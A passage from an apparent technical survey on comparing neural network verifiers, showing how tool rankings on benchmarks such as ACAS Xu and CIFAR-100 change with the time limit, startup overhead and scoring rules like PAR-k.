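ReLU(x₁ − 7x₂ + 6) − ReLU(5x₁ − x₂ − 7),

and the property is that the output never falls below zero. CROWN gives a lower bound of −3.17. The verifier then splits on the first ReLU and considers the case where x₁ − 7x₂ + 6 ≤ 0. Relaxed clipping finds that x₁ can be at most 1 and x₂ at least 5/7, which raises the bound to −2. Complete clipping finds that neither ReLU's input can be positive in this case, so the output is zero and the case is settled. The example keeps the slope of the lower line under each unstable ReLU at 1. With a slope of 0, relaxed clipping would have settled the case as well, so the cheaper method is sometimes enough.

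Complete clipping and the best relaxed variant solved the same number of instances on three competition benchmarks. The table compares their total times on the solved instances.

| Benchmark | Solved by both | Reduction in subproblems | Increase in time per subproblem | Total time, relaxed | Total time, complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSNC, neural controllers | 40 | 12.5 times | 10.7 times | 98 s | 84 s |
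| ACAS Xu | 139 | 1.7 times | 1.9 times | 150 s | 169 s |
| nn4sys | 194 | 1.07 times | 2.6 times | 1,166 s | 2,846 s |

Complete clipping always needed fewer subproblems, but it saved time only on LSNC, where the reduction outweighed the increase in time per subproblem. On nn4sys it removed only 7% of the subproblems and more than doubled the total time. A paper that reports subproblem counts without running times could make a slower method look better.

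The ranking changed on much harder problems. Zhou and colleagues tried to prove that neural controllers keep a simulated drone stable, with a limit of three days per task. On one task, complete clipping finished in 22 hours and relaxed clipping in 58, while α,β-CROWN without clipping timed out. On a larger version, only complete clipping finished, after 29 hours. With a one-day limit, complete clipping would have solved only the first task, and the other two variants would have solved neither.

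Even within ACAS Xu, the faster method depended on the instance's difficulty. On the easier instances, complete clipping took 1.10 seconds and the best relaxed variant took 1.03. On the hardest instance, complete clipping took 6.9 seconds and the relaxed variant took 7.7. These differences are small enough that another run might reverse them.

A tool can also tighten too many bounds. On CNN-A-Mix, refining 20 selected ReLUs per layer solved 86 images in 4.2 seconds on average. Refining every ReLU cut the average number of subproblems from 4,462 to 1,882, but it raised the average time to 8.2 seconds and made one of those images time out. With a longer limit, the slower setting might have solved that image too, which would have tied the two settings.

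The time needed to compute a bound depends on the implementation as well as the bound's tightness. Clip-and-Verify's own solver took 0.0028 seconds for a round of bounds that took Gurobi about 2.5 seconds, with only a small loss of accuracy. A faster implementation can thus let one verifier overtake another at a much shorter time limit, and a ranking based on an older version of a tool may no longer apply.

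### Fewer rounds of refinement

Some verifiers save work by simplifying the network. CEGAR-NN merges neurons to get a smaller network whose output is never lower than the original's. If the smaller network's output stays below a required maximum, so does the original's. If it doesn't, the tool checks whether the violation also occurs in the original network. If not, it splits some of the merged neurons and retries. *Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification* (Cohen, Elboher and colleagues, 2022) introduces CEGARETTE-NN, which builds on CEGAR-NN and also adjusts the property being checked to reduce false alarms.

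In their example, the original network's output is at most 714, and the tool has to prove that it stays at or below 800. After merging, the outputs lie between 1,400 and 1,470, so CEGAR-NN raises a false alarm. CEGARETTE-NN computes that merging added at least 1,400 − 714 = 686 to every output. It can therefore raise the threshold to 1,486, and the merged network passes. Computing the extra bounds takes time in every round, but it may reduce the number of rounds.

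Cohen and colleagues found CEGAR-NN and CEGARETTE-NN close at short limits, with CEGARETTE-NN clearly ahead at long ones. On ACAS Xu, with a two-hour limit, CEGARETTE-NN finished 851 runs and CEGAR-NN finished 397. Yet among the runs both finished, CEGAR-NN was faster on 272 and CEGARETTE-NN on 115. This pattern would be expected if CEGARETTE-NN's extra work helps mainly on hard instances. It doesn't establish that the curves cross, because the plot shows a near-tie at short limits rather than a clear lead for CEGAR-NN.

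The CEGARETTE-NN paper attributes the improvement to fewer false alarms. Its results on handwritten digits support this. Among the runs that both tools finished, over three networks, CEGARETTE-NN needed fewer rounds on 467 and CEGAR-NN on 7. On ACAS Xu, however, CEGAR-NN needed fewer rounds on 73 such runs and CEGARETTE-NN on 2. If CEGARETTE-NN saved rounds there, it must have done so mostly on the runs that CEGAR-NN never finished, where the round counts can't be compared.

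The choice of bounds also affected how many runs CEGARETTE-NN finished. With the crudest bounds, it finished 397 ACAS Xu runs, no more than CEGAR-NN. It finished 833 with the most precise bounds and 851 with a method of intermediate precision that required less computation. A longer time limit did not always put CEGARETTE-NN ahead. On one of the digit networks, with a limit of three days, CEGAR-NN finished 595 runs and CEGARETTE-NN finished 529. Cohen and colleagues point out that small changes to a problem can make this kind of solver follow a very different search path.

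### Early counterexamples and late proofs

Attacks often find counterexamples within seconds, so a tool with a good attack may lead early even if its proofs are slow. Suppose the thirty-instance benchmark also had ten instances with false properties. The fast tool finds each counterexample in 2 seconds, while the tight-bound tool has no attack and needs 60 seconds for each. If the attack doesn't delay the fast tool's proofs, the fast tool leads until 60 seconds instead of 7.6. At 60 seconds, the tight-bound tool goes from 20 solved instances to 30, while the fast tool has solved 22.

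The mix of proofs and counterexamples is a plausible cause, but the comparisons in this section hardly test it. Zhou and colleagues count only verified properties. Cohen and colleagues tried 10,000 random inputs for each digit property and discarded the property if any input violated it, which removed the easiest counterexamples. Plotting proofs and counterexamples separately would test the explanation. If the crossover disappears from both plots, the mix caused it.

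### Crossovers with uncertain causes

The clearest published crossover has no firm explanation. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* compared BaBSR with MIPplanet, which uses Gurobi to solve the whole problem as a mixed-integer program. The test used 1,200 properties of a small digit classifier and a one-hour limit. BaBSR was well ahead on easy properties, but its lead shrank as they got harder, and MIPplanet was slightly ahead on the hardest ones.

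The authors suggest that BaBSR's estimates become unreliable after many splits, so it starts choosing poor ones. The model above doesn't include this, since it assumes that the number of subproblems depends only on the instance and the bounds. On a larger digit classifier, BaBSR stayed ahead throughout. The authors think it may not have made enough splits for its estimates to become unreliable, because solving for one bound took over 5 seconds instead of 0.17. If they are right, the crossover would come roughly thirty times later on the larger network, probably well after the one-hour limit. Nobody has confirmed this by running the tools for longer.

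The comparison had also removed some tools early. It ran the candidates for 100 seconds on properties that MIPplanet could solve in that time, and kept only the tools that did about as well. One of the rejected tools, reluBaB, had the tightest bounds and solved nothing. A tool like that might catch up over an hour, but a 100-second test could not show this.

ERAN, which combines quick approximations with exact solvers, also overtook a faster tool. De Palma and colleagues compared it with BaDNB, their complete verifier built around Proximal. On the Base network, BaDNB averaged 309 seconds and ERAN 806, but BaDNB had 7 timeouts and ERAN 5, so their curves must cross. On Deep, BaDNB averaged 10.5 seconds and ERAN 546, but both solved all 100 properties, so their curves end at the same total. On Wide, BaDNB solved 96 properties and ERAN 91. ERAN ran on 14 CPU cores and BaDNB on a GPU, and the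 tools differ in many other ways, so it's unclear why ERAN did better on the hardest Base properties.

Different time limits can create a false crossover. For two larger networks, De Palma and colleagues took results for ERAN, VeriNet and another tool from a competition with a five-minute limit, which they marked on the plot, but gave their own tools an hour. On one network, BaBSR with Proximal left 18 of 82 properties unsolved, and VeriNet left 19. Because VeriNet never had more than five minutes, this difference is not evidence that BaBSR would win if both had an hour.

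### A lead that lasts

A verifier with tight bounds can also start fast. In the same comparison as BaBSR and MIPplanet, BaBSB solved 185 of 188 ACAS Xu properties (98.40%) within one hour, while Reluplex, an early verifier, solved 149 (79.26%) in two. BaBSB reached 149 in roughly a minute, about a hundred times faster than Reluplex. Reluplex therefore didn't overtake it after that, although it may have led in the first few seconds.

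On a sample of 20 properties, BaBSB spent 1.81 seconds on each subproblem and Reluplex only 0.30, but BaBSB needed far fewer subproblems. It computes tight bounds and splits the input region where it expects the greatest improvement. This works well on ACAS Xu, whose networks have only five inputs. On the digit classifiers, which have 784 inputs, BaBSB did much worse than MIPplanet. Reluplex also used a slower solver for its linear programs, so the gap between it and BaBSB isn't due to their search methods alone.

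The table lists what happened in the main comparisons and how well the evidence supports an explanation.

| Comparison | Limit | What the curves do | Evidence for the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaBSR and MIPplanet, small digit network | 1 hour | Cross | Conjecture: poor splits late in the search |
| Big-M and Gurobi with cuts, all three networks | 1 hour | Cross, as the averages imply | Good: far fewer, costlier subproblems |
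| BaDNB and ERAN, Base | 1 hour | Cross, as the averages imply | Unclear: different methods and hardware |
| BaDNB and ERAN, Deep | 1 hour | Converge at 100 solved | Not applicable |
| Relaxed and complete clipping, nn4sys | Competition limits | Converge at 194 solved | Good: measured cost per subproblem |
| CEGAR-NN and CEGARETTE-NN, ACAS Xu | 2 hours | Start close, then separate | Partial: fewer rounds on digits, but not on ACAS Xu |
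| β-CROWN and the tools with cuts, CNN-A-Mix | 200 s | Not determined by counts and averages | Plausible, but untested |
| BaBSB and Reluplex, ACAS Xu | 2 hours | No crossing after the first minute or so | Good: fewer subproblems, though the solvers differ |

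## Checking whether a ranking depends on the time limit

The running times from a finished comparison are enough to show whether a shorter limit would have changed the ranking. A run that succeeded in 40 seconds would normally have succeeded under any limit of at least 40 seconds and failed under any shorter one. Anyone with the times can therefore recount the solved instances at shorter limits without rerunning the tools, much as Hutter and colleagues simulated small comparisons from large ones. A longer limit needs new runs, because nobody knows whether a timed-out run would have succeeded with more time.

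### The recounting procedure

1. Take the outcome and running time of every run. Drop the answers that the organisers judged incorrect, and state the rule they used.
2. Choose a series of limits, such as 2, 5, 10, 30 and 60 seconds and the full limit. If the instances had different limits, stop at the shortest one or recount each group separately.
3. Count the instances each tool solved within each limit, and rank the tools by that number.
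4. Find the crossovers. For tools A and B, let D(T) = S_A(T) − S_B(T), the difference in the number solved within T seconds. D can change only at the running time of a solved instance, so it is enough to sort those times and update D at each one. The tools change places where D changes sign.
5. Report the range of limits over which each order holds, and the largest lead within that range.

The rule for deciding which answers are incorrect can change the counts a great deal. Kaulen and colleagues scored the 2025 competition twice, first accepting only counterexamples that violated the property exactly, and then allowing a tolerance of one millionth. SobolBox had 1,439 correct and 55 incorrect answers under the strict rule, but 1,057 correct and 437 incorrect with the tolerance. With the tolerance, more counterexamples from other tools were accepted, and these contradicted another 382 of SobolBox's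 answers.

### ACAS Xu in the 2025 competition

The 2025 competition report lists every tool's running time on each of the 186 ACAS Xu instances. The table below recounts the results of four tools, none of which gave an incorrect answer on this benchmark. The full limit was 116 seconds plus an allowance for startup.

| Limit | nnenum | α,β-CROWN | PyRAT | NeuralSAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 167 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
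| 5 s | 181 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 s | 183 | about 185 | 114 | 41 |
| 30 s | 183 | 186 | 160 | 178 |
| 60 s | 184 | 186 | 181 | 178 |
| Full | 186 | 186 | 185 | 186 |

At the full limit, three tools solve every instance and PyRAT solves all but one, so the results at that limit barely separate them. At 5 seconds, nnenum has solved 181 instances and the other three have solved none. The only other tool with any answers by then is SobolBox, which has 158, but its proofs are unsound.

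α,β-CROWN overtakes nnenum at about 9 seconds. It never leads by more than three instances, because nnenum has only three left to solve by then: one takes it 33 seconds and the other two take just over a minute. From 62 seconds the tools are level. The exact moment of the crossover depends on two or three instances, so a repeat of the competition could easily move it by a second. Anyone who needs it more precisely can recount from the result files that the organisers publish.

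### How much of the change comes from startup

These times include startup. On many of the instances with a counterexample, nnenum takes about 1.1 seconds and α,β-CROWN about 6.4. The organisers measured overheads of 0.9 and 6.0 seconds, which leaves roughly 0.2 seconds of work for nnenum and 0.4 for α,β-CROWN. The organisers also seem to have added each tool's overhead to its time limit, because one of NNV's proofs counted even though it took 118 seconds, two more than the stated limit.

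Subtracting the overhead from every time and recounting gives the following.

| Limit, without startup | nnenum | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 178 | about 155 |
| 5 s | 183 | about 185 |
| 10 s | 183 | about 185 |
| 30 s | 183 | 186 |
| 60 s | 184 | 186 |
| Full | 186 | 186 |

The crossover moves from about 9 seconds to between 2 and 3 seconds. Startup therefore accounts for all of nnenum's lead at 5 seconds, which changes from 181 instances to a deficit of about two. At 2 seconds, startup accounts for most of the lead, but nnenum is still ahead by more than twenty instances. Many of α,β-CROWN's proofs need slightly more than 2 seconds of work, whereas nnenum finishes most of the same proofs in about one second.

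For networks like these, nnenum is the better choice for a developer who restarts the tool for each question and wants an answer within 5 seconds. If the tool stayed loaded between questions, the choice would hardly matter at that limit. α,β-CROWN's small lead between 10 and 60 seconds appears in both tables, so startup time does not explain it.

### Two tools that keep changing places

PyRAT and NeuralSAT change places in the ranking three times after the first 10 seconds. They have almost the same overhead, so these changes can't be due to startup.

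| Range of limits | Ahead | Largest lead |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 18 s | PyRAT | 97 |
| 19 to 56 s | NeuralSAT | about 30 |
| 57 to 96 s | PyRAT | 4 |
| 98 s to the full limit | NeuralSAT, with a short tie | 1 |

The solving times explain the first change. NeuralSAT found 41 counterexamples within 8 seconds, solved nothing for the next 10 seconds, and then produced 137 proofs between 18 and 22 seconds. It would therefore have solved 41 instances with a limit of 15 seconds and 178 with a limit of 25 seconds. A short pilot experiment can be misleading if it ends during such a plateau.

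The later changes involve only a few instances. Six of the eight instances that NeuralSAT solved after its burst of proofs have counterexamples, which it found after 66 to 114 seconds. PyRAT solved its last few instances at about the same time, so small differences decided which tool was ahead. One could reasonably call the two tools level from 57 seconds on.

A coarse series of limits can miss crossovers. NeuralSAT led for most of the interval between 10 and 60 seconds, but PyRAT was ahead at both ends, so someone who recounted only at those two limits might conclude that PyRAT led throughout. Updating the difference at every recorded time, as in step 4, avoids this problem and takes a computer no noticeable time.

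### A harder benchmark

ACAS Xu is easy for current tools, so the counts bunch together near the maximum. The CIFAR-100 benchmark from the same competition is harder, and even the top tool, α,β-CROWN, solved only 129 of the 200 instances within the limit of about 100 seconds. Changing the limit could change which tool came second, but α,β-CROWN led from early on. It had found all 29 known counterexamples within 8 seconds, before PyRAT or NeuralSAT had answered anything.

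| Limit | PyRAT | NeuralSAT |
|---|---|---|
| 10 s | about 25 | 23 |
| 20 s | about 50 | 25 |
| 30 s | about 68 | 43 |
| 60 s | about 77 | 81 |
| Full | 86 | 112 |

At 20 seconds, PyRAT has solved twice as many instances as NeuralSAT. NeuralSAT overtakes it at a little over 50 seconds and leads by 26 instances at the end. The crossover here involves more than a handful of instances, and startup time again doesn't explain it. PyRAT had already proved about 25 properties when NeuralSAT completed its first proof on this benchmark, after 20.7 seconds, but NeuralSAT went on to prove many that PyRAT never did. With a 20-second limit, as on the safeNLP benchmark, PyRAT would have ranked above NeuralSAT on these instances.

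The counts leave out four incorrect answers from NeuralSAT. For NNV, it makes more sense to leave the tool out of this ranking entirely and say why. NNV reported proofs on 190 of the 200 instances, all after 75 to 80 seconds, and the organisers marked 19 of them as incorrect. Counting the other 171 would take NNV from no solved instances at a 75-second limit to first place at 80 seconds. But those proofs deserve little trust, because the organisers could catch a false proof only on the 29 instances with a known counterexample, and NNV had claimed a proof on 19 of those. NNV's developers also say that one of its methods offers only probabilistic guarantees, and it may have used that method here.

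### The same instances a year later

The 2026 competition used the ACAS Xu instances again, and Ladner and colleagues also list individual running times. These times appear to exclude startup, because nnenum has several answers at 0.07 seconds despite a measured overhead of 0.9 seconds. A fair comparison between the years therefore requires subtracting startup from the 2025 times too. The table covers the first 100 of the 186 instances, with 2 seconds of working time for each.

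| Year | nnenum | PyRAT |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 95 | 27 |
| 2026 | 50 | 88 |

PyRAT and nnenum swapped places in the ranking between 2025 and 2026. PyRAT's developers had moved it from a machine without a GPU to one with a GPU, which may explain most of its improvement. nnenum ran on the same type of machine in both years, but a different team prepared the 2026 version, which was slower on many instances. For example, nnenum needed about 1 second of work on instance 10 in 2025 and 9.6 seconds in 2026.

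A range of time limits therefore applies only to the tool versions and hardware tested. Among the 2025 entries, nnenum led at limits below 9 seconds, but it would be a mistake to choose a tool now on that basis. The recount should list the tool versions and machine beside each range.

### The SAT 2002 organisers' check

Organisers of solver competitions have long made this kind of check. The organisers of the 2002 SAT Competition stopped each run after a fixed amount of CPU time, which they admitted they had chosen arbitrarily. Le Berre (2002), in *Graphical analysis of SOTA cpu performances*, plotted how many difficult instances the leading solvers had solved within each time, partly to see whether the choice of limit had affected the results.

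In general, the ranking did not depend on the time limit. Most of the curves stopped crossing after about 100 seconds, although the runs could last more than 2,000. There were two exceptions. On industrial problems, the solver 2clseq solved nothing new after 1,000 seconds, while zchaff kept solving problems and overtook it, so 2clseq would probably have looked better under a shorter limit. On handmade problems, the curves of Berkmin and zchaff crossed just after 2,000 seconds. The organisers thought that a bug in Berkmin might be responsible.

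They concluded that 2,500 seconds was enough for the industrial problems and guessed that 1,500 would also have been enough. They were less sure about the handmade problems, where the time needed grew smoothly from one instance to the next. Simon and Chatalic's 2001 comparison of SAT solvers, which Hutter and colleagues cite, offers similar evidence, with much the same results at three different limits.

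The order of the tools can settle while they are still solving new instances. On the industrial problems, zchaff had solved about 40 difficult instances within seconds, 80 within 500 seconds and 104 within 2,400, but the order of most pairs of solvers did not change between 500 and 2,400 seconds. A comparison that reports only the ranking could have used a much shorter time limit than one that reports how many problems a solver can handle.

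Applying the 100-second figure to neural network verifiers would be risky because it comes from different programs on computers from 2002, and those solvers may also have been further apart in performance than verifiers are. On CIFAR-100, the curves for PyRAT and NeuralSAT crossed at about half the time limit. The check itself still works for verifiers, since it needs only the recorded times.

### When shortening is only approximate

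A recount can be wrong for tools that schedule their work by the time limit or whose developers tuned them for it. NeuralSAT's developers say they do no such tuning. But if another team expected a 10-second limit on ACAS Xu, it might have shortened an attack or skipped a slow stage, and the recount would then underestimate its tool. A recount is therefore most reliable for tools with fixed settings. For other tools, it mainly helps identify which limits are worth testing by running the tools again.

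Such a test takes at most 31 minutes per tool, plus startup, on all 186 ACAS Xu instances with a 10-second limit. If the recount shows a crossover near a limit that matters to users, rerunning both tools with one limit below the crossover and one above it would show whether it is real. Repeating these runs several times would be better when the lead is only one or two instances.

### Why a longer limit needs new runs

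Suppose tools X and Y each run on 100 instances with a limit of 600 seconds per instance, and someone later repeats the experiment with a limit of 3,600 seconds.

| Limit | Tool X | Tool Y |
|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 40 | 40 |
| 60 s | 55 | 55 |
| 300 s | 62 | 62 |
| 600 s (original limit) | 65 | 65 |
| 1,800 s | 66 | 78 |
| 3,600 s | 66 | 85 |

The curves are identical up to 600 seconds, so no analysis of the original data could distinguish the tools. Perhaps X runs out of memory on hard instances, while Y has a slow exact stage that starts to produce results after 15 minutes. The original results would fit the opposite outcome equally well, with X at 85 and Y at 66.

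Extending a curve by eye or by a formula assumes that the tool will continue as before. In the SAT 2002 results, the solver Modoc solved about 20 difficult industrial instances in a few seconds and no more up to 500 seconds, but by 2,400 seconds it had solved 26. A forecast from the first 500 seconds would have been too low for Modoc. It might well have been too high for 2clseq, which was ahead of zchaff until it stalled.

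The data do set limits on what could happen. If a tool solved S instances and c of its runs timed out, a longer limit would leave it with at least S and at most S + c solved, provided that it doesn't change its schedule. Runs that ended in "unknown" or an unsupported layer don't belong in c. A's lead over B is therefore safe at every longer limit if

S_A > S_B + c_B.

The condition is strict, but it sometimes settles the ranking. nnenum, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT solved every ACAS Xu instance in 2025, so they would stay tied under any longer time limit, and PyRAT could at best join them. In 2026, α,β-CROWN solved all 18 instances of the VGGNet16 benchmark, and Vibecheck, the runner-up in the competition, solved 16. With more time, Vibecheck could catch up with α,β-CROWN but not overtake it. On CIFAR-100, the bounds are too wide to settle the order. PyRAT trailed NeuralSAT by 26 instances in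 2025 and left 114 unsolved. If a quarter of those were close to finishing, a longer limit could change the order again.

If the bounds don't show whether the ranking depends on the time limit, only the timed-out runs need repeating, unless a tool adjusts its strategy to the limit. In the invented example, X and Y have 35 timeouts each. Rerunning all 70 with a limit of 1,800 seconds would take at most 35 hours, compared with at most 100 hours for rerunning everything.

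### FocusBranch and the five-hour limit

*FOCUSBRANCH* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) shows how these issues arise in practice. It presents a verifier for attacks that can change only a few pixels of an image, but by any amount. The verifier has to show that changing any five pixels, for example, cannot alter the network's answer. A 28-by-28 image has about 2.4 trillion sets of five pixels, so the verifier tries to rule out large groups of sets at once and divides a group only when its bounds are too loose.

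Deng and colleagues compared FocusBranch with CoVerD, an earlier verifier for the same problem, and with an improved version called CoVerD+top-t-GP. They stopped most runs after 1,800 seconds, a tenth of the five hours that CoVerD's developers had allowed per instance. The main comparison covers eleven networks and 740 instances with five changed pixels, and excludes images for which an attack had already found a counterexample.

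| Tool | Solved within 1,800 s |
|---|---|
| FocusBranch | 641 |
| CoVerD+top-t-GP | 375 |
| CoVerD | 100 |

These results strongly support the claim that FocusBranch solves more of these instances within half an hour on the authors' server. A lead of 266 instances is far too large to come from chance differences between runs. With the individual running times, a reader could also count how many instances each verifier solves within any shorter limit.

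The order could still change by five hours, because CoVerD+top-t-GP left 365 instances unsolved and the bound above doesn't rule out a change. To match FocusBranch, it would have to solve 266 of them, or 73%, between half an hour and five hours, even if FocusBranch solved no more. That seems unlikely, though the evidence varies between networks. On one fully connected network with six changed pixels, the improved version of CoVerD solved 19 of 61 instances in 33 seconds on average, which gives little sign that it solved many late in the run. On a convolutional network that classifies pictures of clothing, it solved only 6 of 54 instances with five changed pixels, and those took 846 seconds on average. A tool that is still solving instances late in the run could gain more from extra time.

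One could settle most of the doubt by running CoVerD+top-t-GP on a random 20 of its 365 unsolved instances for up to five hours each, which would take at most 100 hours. If it solved only two or three of the 20, a 73% success rate on the rest would be very implausible.

The comparison on one other network, a CIFAR-10 classifier called bcv5, is much weaker. The authors' machine could not run the older tool, CoVerD+top-t-GP, with the required 50 exact solvers at once, so they used its published results and counted every proof that had needed more than 1,800 seconds as a timeout. FocusBranch solved four of the five instances, and CoVerD+top-t-GP solved three.

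Applying a shorter limit to published times is the same recounting procedure, and it is a sensible way to avoid giving one tool more time than another. CoVerD's planner tries to minimise the expected running time, and nothing in its description suggests that it takes the limit into account, so shortening the limit is probably harmless. The difference in hardware is a bigger problem. Deng and colleagues omit the average time for this network because the two tools ran on different machines, but this also affects the number solved. A proof that took 2,000 seconds on the original machine might have taken 1,700 on theirs, or the other way round.

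The tools differ by only one instance out of five, so either change would be enough to alter the result. FocusBranch's count could also vary between runs, since the FocusBranch paper warns that timing noise affects the tool's planner and that repeated runs may solve slightly different borderline instances. The bcv5 result shows that FocusBranch can solve some instances on this network within 1,800 seconds, but it doesn't show which tool is better there at either 1,800 seconds or five hours.

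## Average times, instance-level comparisons and what to publish

Most comparisons report an average running time beside the number of solved instances. The average often covers only the instances that a tool solved, so a tool can look slow because it solved more. In the ten-instance example, tool A took 1.7 seconds on average for its six solved instances, and tool B took 136 seconds for its nine. If B had given up on its four slowest instances, none of which A solved, its average would have been 9.4 seconds.

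The same thing happened with the three verifiers that König ran on the digit network 5_100. α,β-CROWN solved the most instances in the least total time, yet its estimated average of 67 seconds per solved instance was the highest, compared with 21 for VeriNet and 20 for Oval. α,β-CROWN may have been no slower than VeriNet on any instance that VeriNet solved. If it solved those 580 instances in 21 seconds each and another 288 in 160 seconds each, its average would be 67 seconds.

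Averaging over the instances that both tools solved avoids this problem. In the example, both solved five instances, on which A averages 1.8 seconds and B averages 9.4. This compares their speed fairly on those five, but it leaves out every instance that only one tool solved. The shared instances also tend to be easy, because even the weaker tool solved them.

### Penalised averages

Another approach is to give unsolved instances a time as well. The penalised average running time, PAR-k, counts each of them as k times the limit. For N instances and a limit of T seconds,

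PAR-k = (total time on solved instances + k × T × number unsolved) / N.

A lower value is better. The table applies this to the ten-instance example, with A's value first in each cell.

| Limit | Solved | Mean time when solved | PAR-1 | PAR-2 | PAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 6 / 4 | 1.7 / 8.8 | 5.0 / 9.5 | 9.0 / 15.5 | 41 / 64 |
| 20 s | 6 / 6 | 1.7 / 11.2 | 9.0 / 14.7 | 17.0 / 22.7 | 81 / 87 |
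| 60 s | 6 / 7 | 1.7 / 18.1 | 25.0 / 30.7 | 49.0 / 48.7 | 241 / 193 |
| 300 s | 6 / 8 | 1.7 / 40.9 | 121 / 93 | 241 / 153 | 1,201 / 633 |
| 3,600 s | 6 / 9 | 1.7 / 136 | 1,441 / 483 | 2,881 / 843 | 14,401 / 3,723 |

B's mean time on solved instances rises with every increase in the limit, although B itself doesn't change. Under PAR-2, A is well ahead at 10 seconds and B is well ahead at an hour. At 60 seconds the order depends on k. A leads under PAR-1, while B leads narrowly under PAR-2 and clearly under PAR-10.

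B has the better PAR-k when

k × T × (S_B − S_A) > t_B − t_A,

where S is the number of instances a tool solved and t is its total time on them. Each extra solved instance is thus worth k × T seconds. At a limit of 60 seconds, B has solved one more instance than A and spent 117 more seconds on its solved instances. That instance is worth 60 seconds under PAR-1 and 120 under PAR-2.

With a large enough k, PAR-k ranks tools by the number of instances solved and uses total time only to break ties. Hutter and colleagues describe this as PAR with an infinite penalty and note that the SAT Competition ranked solvers this way in 2009. Any k at least as large as the number of instances gives the same order, because the time on solved instances can't add up to more than N × T. PAR-10 therefore follows the solved count in the example, but it may not in a larger comparison. With 960 instances and a limit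 of 600 seconds, PAR-10 counts each unsolved instance as 6,000 seconds. A tool that solved one more instance than its rival but took 10 seconds longer on each of 800 others would have the worse score.

Hutter and colleagues used k = 10 for their experiments on solver settings and got very similar results with k = 1 and k = 100. The choice of k matters more when two tools are close. On 5_100 the tools are far apart, with PAR-2 scores of about 175 seconds for α,β-CROWN, 487 for VeriNet and 672 for Oval. Solved counts rank them in the same order.

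PAR-k counts each unsolved instance as a fixed penalty rather than its actual running time, so it can far exceed the computing time a verifier uses. If A stops with "unknown" after 2.5 seconds on each of its four unsolved instances, its ten runs average 2 seconds, yet its PAR-1 at the one-hour limit is 1,441 seconds. The penalty represents how bad it is to get no answer, and it may be far too high for someone who can quickly hand the question to another tool.

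An average can also depend on which other tools are in the comparison. König and colleagues count each failure as the full limit of 3,600 seconds, as in PAR-1, but average only over instances that at least one of the compared tools solved. On one group of 2,500 instances, VeriNet averaged 263 seconds by this rule. Including the 587 instances that none of the tools solved would raise its average to about 1,050 seconds.

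The median is less sensitive to a few slow runs, but it can hide failures. At the one-hour limit, A's median is 2.5 seconds and B's is 16, even though A left four instances unsolved and B left one. Hutter and colleagues warn that a solver can have a good median and still never finish on almost half of the instances.

### VNN-COMP's former time bonus

VNN-COMP used to include speed in its scores. Under the 2021 rules, described by Bak and colleagues, the fastest tool on each solved instance received 2 extra points and the second fastest received 1, on top of the usual 10 for a correct answer. The organisers treated times within 0.2 seconds of each other as equal. A counterexample that a simple attack could find earned only 1 point, so on those instances the speed bonus could be twice the score for the answer.

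The organisers dropped the bonus in 2023, according to *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2023). The change can look more recent because the 2024 and 2025 rules repeat the statement that there was no bonus "as opposed to previous years" (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024, *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*; Kaulen and colleagues).

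In the ten-instance example, the bonus would have broken the tie at 20 seconds. Each tool gets 60 points for its six answers, but A is the fastest on all six of its instances and scores 72. B is second on five and the only solver of one, so it scores 67. At 60 seconds, B's seventh answer would put it ahead by 79 to 72.

On a large benchmark, the bonus could outweigh a difference in the number of instances solved. Suppose two tools solve the same 100 instances, one is always faster, and the slower tool solves eight more. The faster tool would win by 1,200 points to 1,196.

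One reasonable argument for rewarding speed is that solved counts can't separate tools that solve every instance, as three did on ACAS Xu in 2025, even though their running times may differ by a factor of ten. Ladner and colleagues still describe the competition's goal as comparing tools "in terms of scalability and speed".

But the bonus was a crude measure of speed. Finishing 0.3 seconds ahead of another tool earned as much as finishing ten minutes ahead. Startup overhead could also decide which tool received it, as with ERAN's two modes in 2021. The bonus also depended on the other entrants. If tool A beat tool B on an instance, A gained one point on B when they were the two fastest tools, two points when a third tool finished between them, and nothing when two other tools beat them both. Publishing solved counts at several limits gives readers more information about speed and doesn't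 require anyone to decide how many points each second is worth.

Since the rule change in 2023, a tool in the competition has lost nothing by answering after 99 seconds on an instance with a 100-second limit. Its developers may therefore have chosen settings that solve more instances within the limit but answer later, which is another reason to treat a recount at a short limit as approximate.

### Scatter plots

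A scatter plot shows which instances each of two tools solved, which neither an average nor a cactus plot does. Each point is one instance, with tool A's time on the horizontal axis and tool B's on the vertical axis, usually on logarithmic scales. Points on the diagonal are instances on which both tools took equally long, and points above it are instances on which A was faster.

Unsolved instances go at the time limit, so they lie along the top or right edge. In the example, instance 3 is on the top edge because A solved it in 1 second and B timed out. Instances 7 to 10 are on the right edge because only B solved them. The other five are above the diagonal.

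A reader can also use the plot to check a shorter limit by drawing a vertical and a horizontal line at that time. The lines divide the instances into four groups.

| Limit | Both solve | Only A | Only B | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 4 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 20 s | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 60 s | 5 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3,600 s | 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 |

At 10 seconds B adds nothing to A, whereas at an hour it solves four instances that A can't.

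König and colleagues used such plots in a study of eight complete verifiers. They collected 79 image classifiers from earlier papers, 41 trained on MNIST digits and 38 on CIFAR-10, and tested 100 images on each. Five of the verifiers ran on a single CPU core with 3 GB of memory, and three ran on a GPU. Every run had a limit of 3,600 seconds. They mostly used default settings, because they wanted to know what a user would get without tuning. The main analysis used a perturbation radius of 0.012, and they later repeated it with eight other radii.

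On the CIFAR-10 networks with ReLUs, the two best CPU tools were Neurify, which solved 915 of 2,500 instances, and VeriNet, which solved 841. Each solved instances that the other missed, so many points lay on the edges of their scatter plot. Running both for 1,800 seconds each would have solved 963 instances with the same maximum CPU time as running one for an hour. Splitting the time helped much less on the MNIST networks, where VeriNet alone solved 1,799 instances and sharing the time with nnenum raised this to 1,817.

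Some of these differences come from software support rather than from the verification methods. Neurify accepts images only in certain array formats, which explains most of its failures on MNIST. BaDNB, one of the GPU tools, solved the most CIFAR-10 instances but only 1,188 of the 2,500 MNIST instances. Its other 1,312 MNIST runs all ended in errors, so more time would not have helped.

### Marginal contribution and Shapley value

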